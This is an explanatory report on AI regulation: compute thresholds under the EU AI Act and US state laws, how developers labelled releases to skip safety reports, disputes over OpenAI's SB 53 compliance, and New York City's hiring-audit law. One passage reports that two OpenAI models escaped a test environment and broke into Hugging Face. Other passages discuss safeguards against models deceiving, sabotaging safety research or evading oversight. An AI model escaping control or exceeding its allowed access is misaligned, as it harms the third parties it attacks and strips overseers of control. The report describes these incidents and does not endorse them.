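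| Law | Training compute | Revenue test | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | Over 10²³, as an indication | None | In force |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Over 10²⁵, as a presumption | None | In force |
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million, for the heavier duties | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million, for the heavier duties | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
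| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million, for the heavier duties | Takes effect 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 |

### The two EU thresholds

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but it gives no test for either. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. The Commission first proposed a lower threshold but raised it because several models in its original sample came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it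 did not think the Act should cover.

The indicator can wrongly include or exclude a model. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training used 10²⁴ FLOP, and a smaller model can qualify if it is exceptionally versatile. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, inform firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source providers are exempt from the documentation requirement but must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

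The Act itself sets the 10²⁵ threshold. It presumes that a model above the threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore poses a systemic risk. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack, even if the model is open-source. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

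### California's threshold and the laws that copied it

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025 and archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, designed for generality of output and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, ten times the EU's upper threshold.

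Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. Frontier developers must publish basic facts about each model they release, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents to the state. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, such as the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon and kill more than 50 people.

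New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, originally applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the act now follows California's definition of a frontier model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that revenue now determines who counts as a large developer, and AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* gives the threshold as $500 million.

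Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026 with the same two figures, according to American Legal Blogger. Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. The audits and risk frameworks become mandatory in January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers of the largest models will operate in all three states.

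Congress could still replace that standard. On 4 June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a discussion draft of a federal bill, announced in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Its requirements for large frontier developers would apply above $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* describes a lower tier that also has a revenue test, whereas the states apply no such test to ordinary frontier developers. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the draft could override all three state laws.

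The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected the draft the day it came out (*House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft*, 2026). The sponsors do not appear to have introduced it by early December, and a bill introduced now would lapse when the new Congress meets in January.

### Estimating training compute

The Commission describes two methods for estimating training compute. In one, a provider multiplies the number of chips by the running time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the average share of that speed in use. One example is an image generator trained for 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak of 300 trillion operations per second, running at half that speed. Its training took about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, just over the lower threshold.

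The other method needs only the size of the model and of its training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and training takes about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. The formula suits large "dense" language models, which use all their parameters for every token.

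Take two models, each trained on 15 trillion tokens:

- With 70 billion parameters, the estimate is 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- With 400 billion parameters, it is 6 × (400 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Both are well above 10²³. The 400-billion-parameter model also crosses the EU's systemic-risk threshold, but its training compute is only about a third of California's threshold. Its developer must notify the Commission but has no duties under the three state laws.

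Adding training data can put a model over a threshold as easily as adding parameters. The Commission's sample includes small models trained on 36 trillion tokens. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on that many tokens would take about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is also over the EU threshold.

Providers must estimate training compute before the main training run starts, track it afterwards, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed 10²⁵ FLOP or will do so. The Commission accepts a 30% margin of error. A provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, so a model can exceed the threshold even when an honest estimate puts it below.

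### Which computation counts

The EU and California both count work done after the main training run, but the Commission's guidelines are much more detailed than California's statute.

| Computation | EU 10²⁵ threshold | California |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning (further training, often for a particular task) | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning (adjusting a model by scoring its attempts) | Counts | Counts |
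| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training the larger model that a smaller one learns from (distillation) | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training a separate model that scores answers | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Safety testing and failed experiments | Does not count | Not mentioned |

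The Commission counts all compute that directly updates a model's parameters, though it does not list reinforcement learning by name. For models without systemic risk, it counts no other compute.

The treatment of distillation matters most for small models. Suppose a developer uses the 400-billion-parameter model to generate one trillion tokens of training text, and then trains an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens that include this text. Training the small model takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Generating the text takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 8 × 10²³ FLOP. The total that counts is about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the large model is excluded. The small model stays far below 10²⁵ FLOP however much of the large model's skill it acquires.

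This exclusion is hard to reconcile with the Commission's general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. But without the exclusion, almost any small model distilled from a very large one would fall under the presumption.

### The one-third rule for modified models

Many firms adapt a model that someone else trained. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a firm becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. That threshold is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 70-billion-parameter model and 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the 400-billion-parameter one. In both cases, this is enough compute to train the whole model on another 5 trillion tokens, a third of the original 15 trillion.

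Few firms do anything on that scale. Fine-tuning either model on 10 billion tokens would take less than 0.1% of the original compute, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the typical figure for fine-tuning below 1%. The Commission describes its rule as mainly forward-looking.

If the original developer has not disclosed its compute and the modifying firm can't estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ for original models that pose a systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the threshold drops from 2.1 × 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²², which a firm would reach with about 80 billion tokens of further training. A developer that doesn't disclose its compute can therefore make its customers more likely to become providers.

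A firm that crosses the one-third threshold by modifying a systemic-risk model takes on the full systemic-risk duties, including notification. If it modifies any other general-purpose model, it need only document the modification. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the one-third rule does not apply to the original developer. The Commission treats a developer's later versions built on the same main training run as the same model, so the developer cannot restart the count by renaming one.

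Version C's vendor trains nothing, so it normally isn't the provider of the language model. The one exception is when the model's developer has clearly excluded distribution and use in the EU and the vendor sells the résumé tool there anyway. The Commission then treats the vendor as the model's provider.

California has no one-third rule. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, so a firm that only fine-tunes another company's frontier model probably does not qualify. But the statute counts the original training run towards the modified model's total, so that reading is open to some dispute.

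### Contesting the presumption, and designation below the threshold

When a provider notifies the Commission of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, it can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. It would usually try to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, using evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark scores. The provider has the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call into question the presumption that the model poses systemic risk. It cannot rely on safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model still poses a risk even if safeguards reduce it. The duties for models with systemic risk apply until the provider receives a decision in its favour.

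Because "most advanced" is a relative standard, this argument becomes easier to make for an existing model as newer ones improve. The 400-billion-parameter model might have ranked among the best when legislators chose the threshold in 2023. In December 2026, its provider would have a reasonable case if the model scored far below the leading models, especially since its compute is less than four times the threshold and the Commission takes that margin into account.

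The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel that advises it. Even the distilled 8-billion-parameter model could qualify if it performed well enough. The duties begin when the provider learns of the decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

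If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold, the Commission can designate the model and fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, the same maximum as for most breaches of provider duties. In that case, the duties apply from the date the model crossed the threshold.

### How many models are above each threshold

Public counts are rough and incomplete, but many models are probably above 10²³ FLOP, because even small ones reach that level. The eight models in the Commission's sample all have 4 billion parameters or fewer, and seven of them are at or above 10²³ FLOP.

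The available figures conflict on how many models exceed the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reports more than 30, but another page on the same website from the same month gives 12, and both credit the research group Epoch AI. The higher figure seems more plausible because Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months.

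Outsiders cannot count the models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations with much confidence. Companies do not always disclose the compute they used, or even track it exactly, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025).

### Whether compute is a good measure

A fixed threshold goes out of date and can become, in Schuett's terms, over-inclusive and under-inclusive at the same time. As developers buy more computing power, models that are no longer exceptional cross the threshold. Better training methods also let developers reach the same level of ability with less computing power, so some capable models stay below it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

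A model's abilities also depend on how much computation it uses to answer. Many models do better if they reason at length, or produce several answers and choose the best. No current law attaches duties to this computation, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). The paper suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons longer or tries repeatedly, which would put the second model far below both the California and the EU systemic-risk thresholds. These figures appear to be illustrative, but more computation when answering does make up for less training.

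*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes measuring models by a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and inference compute, the compute used to answer. With equal weights, a model with a tenth of the training compute would get the same score if it used ten times the inference compute. This would probably track ability better than training compute alone, but it is harder to apply. Customers often decide how long a model reasons, so a developer could not be sure of the score before release.

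*Beyond Training* also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on ways to build a frontier-level model below the training compute threshold. Besides letting a model use more compute when it answers, a developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models or expand an existing model. The EU's counting rules partly address this by requiring a provider that starts from existing weights to include the compute that produced them.

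Defenders of compute thresholds see them as a first filter that picks out the models regulators should examine more closely. A first filter does not have to measure danger exactly, and the Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for capabilities. But a provider can estimate compute before training begins, whereas most capability tests can be run only once a model exists. Compute is also relatively easy to detect, because a few companies make nearly all the chips.

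That defence works better for the EU than for California. The Commission can exempt a harmless model above the threshold, add a dangerous one below it and change the threshold. SB 53 provides for none of these. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and it must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. But only the legislature can change the definitions, so California's only test of a model's size is 10²⁶ operations, with no later assessment of its abilities.

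The EU's flexibility helps only if the Commission uses it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that the year's priorities included a review of the compute threshold but not work on the other criteria for systemic risk. By April, according to Bertuzzi, the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and EU governments. As of December 2026, the threshold still appears to be 10²⁵ FLOP.

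### What the revenue test leaves out

The states' revenue test exempts smaller companies from the requirement to have risk frameworks and, in Illinois, from audits. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

Revenue is a poor guide to who can train a frontier model, because a start-up can pay for training with investors' money. One chip in the Commission's examples has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, 10²⁶ operations would take about 56 million chip-hours, which would cost about $112 million at $2 an hour. A start-up with no sales could spend that and still not be a large frontier developer. It would have to publish basic facts about its model and report critical incidents, but it would not need a plan for catastrophic risk. New York's original test would have covered it, because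 that test was based on spending on compute.

The heavier duties begin the year after a developer's revenue first passes $500 million, so a developer that crosses the threshold in 2027 takes them on in 2028. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a large company cannot avoid the test by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary with no sales. But an affiliate must control the developer, be controlled by it or share a controlling owner with it, so a minority investor's revenue does not count, even if its investment is large.

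High revenue alone doesn't subject a company to these duties either. A company with billions in sales and a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train is outside all three state laws. In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

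## How frontier developers describe their releases

Outsiders rarely know how much compute a developer used to train a model, but they can see how the developer describes the release, such as "experimental" or "not a frontier model". Since 2025, several such descriptions have determined which safety documents the public received, and when. The most important document is the system card or model card, in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, American developers published these cards because they had promised to or their competitors did.

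### Labels under voluntary policies

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said the model "is not a frontier model, so there won't be a separate system card", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), which noted that AI companies normally publish one. The statement did not define "frontier". In its launch announcement, OpenAI advertised large gains in coding and said that paid graders preferred websites built by GPT-4.1 to those by the older GPT-4o 80% of the time.

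OpenAI first meant to offer GPT-4.1 only to software developers, but added it to ChatGPT after users asked for it, VentureBeat reported. OpenAI continued to label it as not a frontier model. The company's head of safety systems argued that GPT-4.1 raised substantial safety questions, but not the same ones as a frontier model, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. The company also launched a web page for its internal safety test results. The label may have been fair, since a model can beat its predecessor at coding and still trail the best models. But OpenAI did not tie the label to anything an outsider could measure.

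Google's "experimental" label for Gemini 2.5 Pro is harder to defend. Google released the model under that label on 25 March 2025, without a model card. In the launch post, *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025) called the model state-of-the-art on many benchmarks and wrote that it ranked first on LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported that the release apparently broke promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. The newsletter Transformer made the same charge and called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory.

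Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after the model's launch. One governance expert called the card "meager", according to Kahn and Nolan (2025). In it, Google promised a detailed report once the 2.5 series was generally available. According to Gülen's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025), Google's policy was to publish technical reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage. This policy let Google release its best model to the public and postpone the full report for as long as it kept the experimental label.

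xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did not need a label. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, claiming to have run internal evaluations but giving no details, as Fortune (2025) reported. In August it published a safety policy and then broke it by releasing a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, according to the watchdog AI Lab Watch, whose finding appears in Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*.

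### What counts as a release in law

SB 53 and the EU's AI Act replace most of these labels with legal tests. The California entries below come from AGORA's copy of SB 53, and the EU entries from the AI Act and the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models.

| | California SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Not defined | A new main training run; the provider's later versions built on it remain the same model |
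| Substantially modified model | Large developers set their own criteria | No separate test for a provider's own models, but it must keep its documentation up to date |
| Release | "Deploy": make the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software | "Placing on the market": first supply in the EU for commercial distribution or use, paid or free |
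| Trial access | Not deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model | Research and development before market release are outside the Act |

In California, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results in the report. A system card satisfies the requirement if it contains the necessary information.

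Neither of the 2025 explanations would have worked under these rules. Whether GPT-4.1 was a frontier model would have depended on its training compute, not on OpenAI's view of its abilities. Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro would have counted as deployment despite the "experimental" label, because the public had access from the first day. If the model's training compute was above California's threshold, a report 22 days later would have been late.

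A developer could still describe early customers as evaluators and argue that their access is not deployment. That argument would be weak if the customers mostly used the model for their own work. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, OpenAI's June 2026 "preview" of GPT-5.6 was open only to users chosen by the US government. OpenAI published a system card for it anyway.

"Substantially modified" gives developers more freedom, because under SB 53 each large developer must explain in its own safety framework how it decides when a change is big enough to require a new report. Suppose a developer releases a chat model in January and, after further training, a coding version in April. In the EU, both versions are the same model, and the developer updates its documents. In California, the developer must publish a second report if the coding version meets the developer's own criteria for "substantially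 modified". The EU uses the term "substantial modification" for AI systems such as a résumé ranker, not for models. For firms that modify someone else's model, the Commission uses the one-third compute rule.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 lets large developers write their own safety frameworks but requires them to comply with what they wrote, so a label that a company invented can trigger a legal duty. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes this arrangement as trusting companies to design their own practices while government bodies verify what they claim.

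On 5 February 2026 OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking that law, SB 53. The group alleged that the "High" label required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

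OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company intended to require those safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any High model used internally needed the safeguards.

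OpenAI treated two similar uncertainties differently. It labeled the model's cyber skills High as a precaution because it had no definitive evidence that they reached that level but couldn't rule it out. It did not take the same precaution for long-range autonomy, although it had only proxies and no robust test.

The card reports that the model passed 80% of the scenarios in a simulated network, up from about 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI took this as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government testing centre also saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis. But it solved none of the multi-stage challenges in an outside benchmark that tested planning and recovery from errors.

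The critics have the better argument about the wording. SB 53 requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish, and OpenAI admits that readers could take its framework to mean what Midas says. The law excuses a misleading statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith, but this exception doesn't cover the duty to follow the framework. OpenAI also acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed activity only afterwards, would not have been adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal risks. A court could still accept OpenAI's reading. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no court appears to have ruled on the allegation by early December 2026.

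The episode also exposed a gap in SB 53. A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but the law does not define the term, as DLA Piper (2025) pointed out. OpenAI presented its narrower reading as a clarification.

### Two frameworks and the missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. OpenAI describes it as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its safety framework under the EU's code of practice. The Preparedness Framework remains OpenAI's own policy. It uses the labels "High" and "Critical", while the *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts risks into tiers from one to three.

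In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) found that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance and pointed to its system cards and safety frameworks.

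The omission matters little for cyberattacks. OpenAI labelled Astra "Critical" in its *Safety overview* (2026), and its definition of Critical is nearly the same as that of tier three, so a reader can work out the tier. The charge is stronger on loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct or shut down a model. According to Midas, the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of that risk, so a reader cannot infer a tier from the older labels.

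OpenAI could defend itself by pointing to its own text, which commits it to using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. But SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of any loss-of-control assessment it made under the legal framework. If it made none, it would need to explain why its framework allowed it to skip one of the four risks it had listed.

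### Models used only inside the company

A developer can use a model internally for months before selling it, and a company's most capable model is often unreleased. SB 53 covers such models, but mostly without public disclosure. A large developer's framework must address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and must explain how the company reviews safeguards before it uses a model "extensively" internally. The statute does not define "extensively". The developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its internal-use assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report until it deploys the model.

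OpenAI's legal framework covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks from a model circumventing oversight.

The EU's position is less clear. Recital 97 of the AI Act says that the duties for models should not apply when a provider uses its own model only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. If a developer claimed the exemption for a powerful research model, a regulator could cite the rule on systemic risk. A developer that plans to sell the model has a weaker case for the exemption, because its duty to notify the Commission can begin before training ends.

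These rules became important in July 2026, when two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had labelled GPT-5.6 "High" under its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* that several experts thought the models had reached "Critical". OpenAI had pledged in the framework to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

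OpenAI did not say whether the models met the standard, and promised a technical report after a review. Even the founder of the Midas Project thought the answer was disputable, because one route to the Critical label requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws in this attack may not have been severe enough. He also argued that models which reportedly worked alone for days clearly had long-range autonomy. That undermines OpenAI's February defence for these later models, but does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability.

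Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. According to the blogger Alex Goryachev, the request included monitoring frontier models during training and evaluation.

### Checking a release from outside

A checker can compare five things.

1. **The release name.** Collect every name the developer has used, because names can change and do not always form a sequence. In a later model card, Google renamed its first Gemini 2.5 Pro "Preview" as "Experimental (03-25)" and gave the name "Preview" to a May version. OpenAI released a GPT-5.3-Codex but no GPT-5.3 Thinking, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) makes clear.

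2. **The compute estimate.** Use a disclosed figure or estimate one from the model's size and training data, then allow for error. Suppose an outside estimate is 8 × 10²⁵ operations and could be wrong by a factor of two either way. The range runs from 4 × 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁶. The model is then above the EU's systemic-risk threshold, but it could be on either side of California's.

3. **The developer's own risk tier.** Check which framework the label comes from and whether that framework is the one the law enforces. Then look for a result in every risk category that the legal framework lists.

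4. **The date of the report.** Compare it with the first day any outside customer could use the model. OpenAI initially limited GPT-6 Astra to businesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), but supplying businesses is still deployment, so 3 September is the date that counts. OpenAI published the card that day. It revised the card on 9 September, as the change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows, so a checker should save the first version.

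5. **The version actually served.** Compare the card with the developer's release notes. In February 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT but kept it available to software developers. A month earlier it had changed the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant by editing the standing instructions that the model receives, without giving the model a new name. The version that testers examined may also differ from the one on sale. For GPT-5.3-Codex, hired testers attacked one of the main safeguards using earlier models, and OpenAI sends some high-risk requests to a less capable model.

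A mismatch is a reason to ask the developer or the regulator for an explanation. It does not prove a violation, because a late card does not violate SB 53 if the model is below the threshold.

### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders usually can't see the exact compute. They also can't usually tell whether two products came from the same training run, so they struggle to apply the EU's definition of a new model. They see only part of the safety evidence, too. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex summarizes an internal safeguards report that the company did not publish in full. SB 53 lets developers redact documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security if they describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years. The AI Act does not require providers to publish their safety evaluations.

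Reports of critical safety incidents are also exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor an annual summary of them, using only anonymized and aggregated information.

*SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026), an article on a minor news site, reports that SpaceXAI, xAI's successor, released Grok 4.5 in July 2026 without a model card. If the model's training compute was above the threshold in California's SB 53, the company had to publish a transparency report, though it could have put the information on an ordinary web page. If the compute was below the threshold, the company had no obligations under SB 53. Without a compute figure, an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the law required one.

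## How employers kept hiring tools outside New York City's audit law

Researchers have studied the same difficulty much more closely under New York City's hiring law, the best-documented case of firms labelling products out of a legal definition. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers to get a yearly bias audit of any hiring tool that weighs heavily enough in decisions to count as an automated employment decision tool (AEDT), and to post a summary on their websites. By September 2024 only about 25 companies had posted one, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. Some of the rest used no such tool, and others used one but concluded that the law didn't cover it.

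### How the definition took shape

The city council passed the law in 2021 and left the details to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) records a first draft in September 2022 and a second in December, each followed by a public hearing. The second draft drew 19 online comments, including from the hiring software vendor Workday, the Society for Human Resource Management, several audit firms and the New York Civil Liberties Union.

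Groves and colleagues (2024) analysed public comments on the rule and interviewed auditors for *Auditing Work*. According to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), the study found that industry lobbying shaped the definition of an automated employment decision tool (AEDT). Lobbying also helped to limit the required audits to race and sex, leaving out age, disability and pregnancy. The comments show what employers asked for but not whether any employer later relied on the wording they got, and the people who advised employers are a better source on that question.

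### What employers told their lawyers and auditors

Two months after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black asked several lawyers and an auditor why so few audits had appeared (*NYC AI Audit Law*). Paul White, the auditor, said several clients had put their audits aside after the final rule of April 2023. The rule had made clear that the law covers a tool only if its output outweighs the other factors, and these clients told him they had enough human involvement to fall outside the law. James Sherer, a lawyer at BakerHostetler, had heard from organizations that considered their tool "not sufficiently determinative".

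Jey Kumarasamy of Luminos Law thought many companies were reasonable to take this position, but he said that in many cases recruiters will not read all of the lowest-ranked applications. If so, humans are involved in the final choice but not in the first cut, as in the earlier example of 500 applications cut to 30. K.C. Halm of Davis Wright Tremaine made nearly the same argument to Fleischer-Black.

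Employers also considered limiting or ending their use of AI in hiring. Kumarasamy had seen internal discussions about switching AI tools off for New York City jobs, though he didn't know whether those companies went ahead. Sherer warned that excluding the city's diverse applicants could worsen a tool's results for everyone else. Michael Schulman of Morrison & Foerster told Columbia News Service that some employers had given up AI in hiring altogether. Both approaches are lawful, because an employer that actually stops using a tool has no audit to publish.

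Sherer said a third group may have read "publish" narrowly and shown their audits only to candidates. This reading is weak because the law requires information about the audit to be "publicly available", according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

All of these accounts are second-hand, and the clients are unnamed. White also loses work when clients drop audits, but the lawyers, who had less reason to exaggerate, gave similar accounts.

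### A search of 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports the first systematic count of audit reports and of the notices that employers must give applicants. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for these documents as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes per employer on its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked the students' findings and removed anything that was neither an audit report nor a notice.

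| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both documents.

The sample came mostly from firms that had hired recent Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops, warehouses or restaurants. The researchers also included employers from their pilot study, which had collected published audits, and this probably raised the 5% figure. Other features of the design lowered the counts. The students didn't submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. They also missed two audits that turned up in a later round of emails to employers.

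The replies to those emails are the most direct evidence of self-classification. Of the 26 employers that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the others said it used these tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York City jobs. However, 26 replies is a small sample, and the published summary doesn't separate employers that had no tool from those that had one and judged it to be outside the law.

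Some employers seemed unsure whether the law covered their tools. One posted an audit under a long disclaimer saying its tool was not an automated employment decision tool. Others posted statements that they did not rely solely on such tools, which isn't enough to put a tool outside the law.

### Null compliance and its seven explanations

Wright and colleagues could not determine how many employers were breaking the law. They coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an employer is either complying or not, but the public cannot tell which.

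The paper lists seven possible explanations for a missing document but does not settle the legal position for any of them. The second column gives the likely legal position for each.

| Explanation | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no AEDT | No |
| It uses one but doesn't know about the law | Yes |
| It uses a tool and has decided that the law doesn't cover it | Only if it is wrong |
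| It accepts that the law applies and is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the tool in the meantime |
| It has an audit and withholds it to reduce its legal risk | Yes |
| It has an audit and sends its notices by email or post | No, as long as the audit summary is public |
| It has posted the documents where they are hard to find | Arguably, since the summary must be easy to see |

Only the third explanation is labelling out, and even that can be honest and correct.

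Published audits don't show how many employers the law covers either, since a firm may publish an audit it doesn't owe, out of caution or for its reputation. Because errors are possible in both directions, the 5% is not a compliance rate. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor and author of a book on hiring algorithms, told Columbia News Service that the low numbers probably mean low compliance. She may well be right, but the count alone isn't enough to show it.

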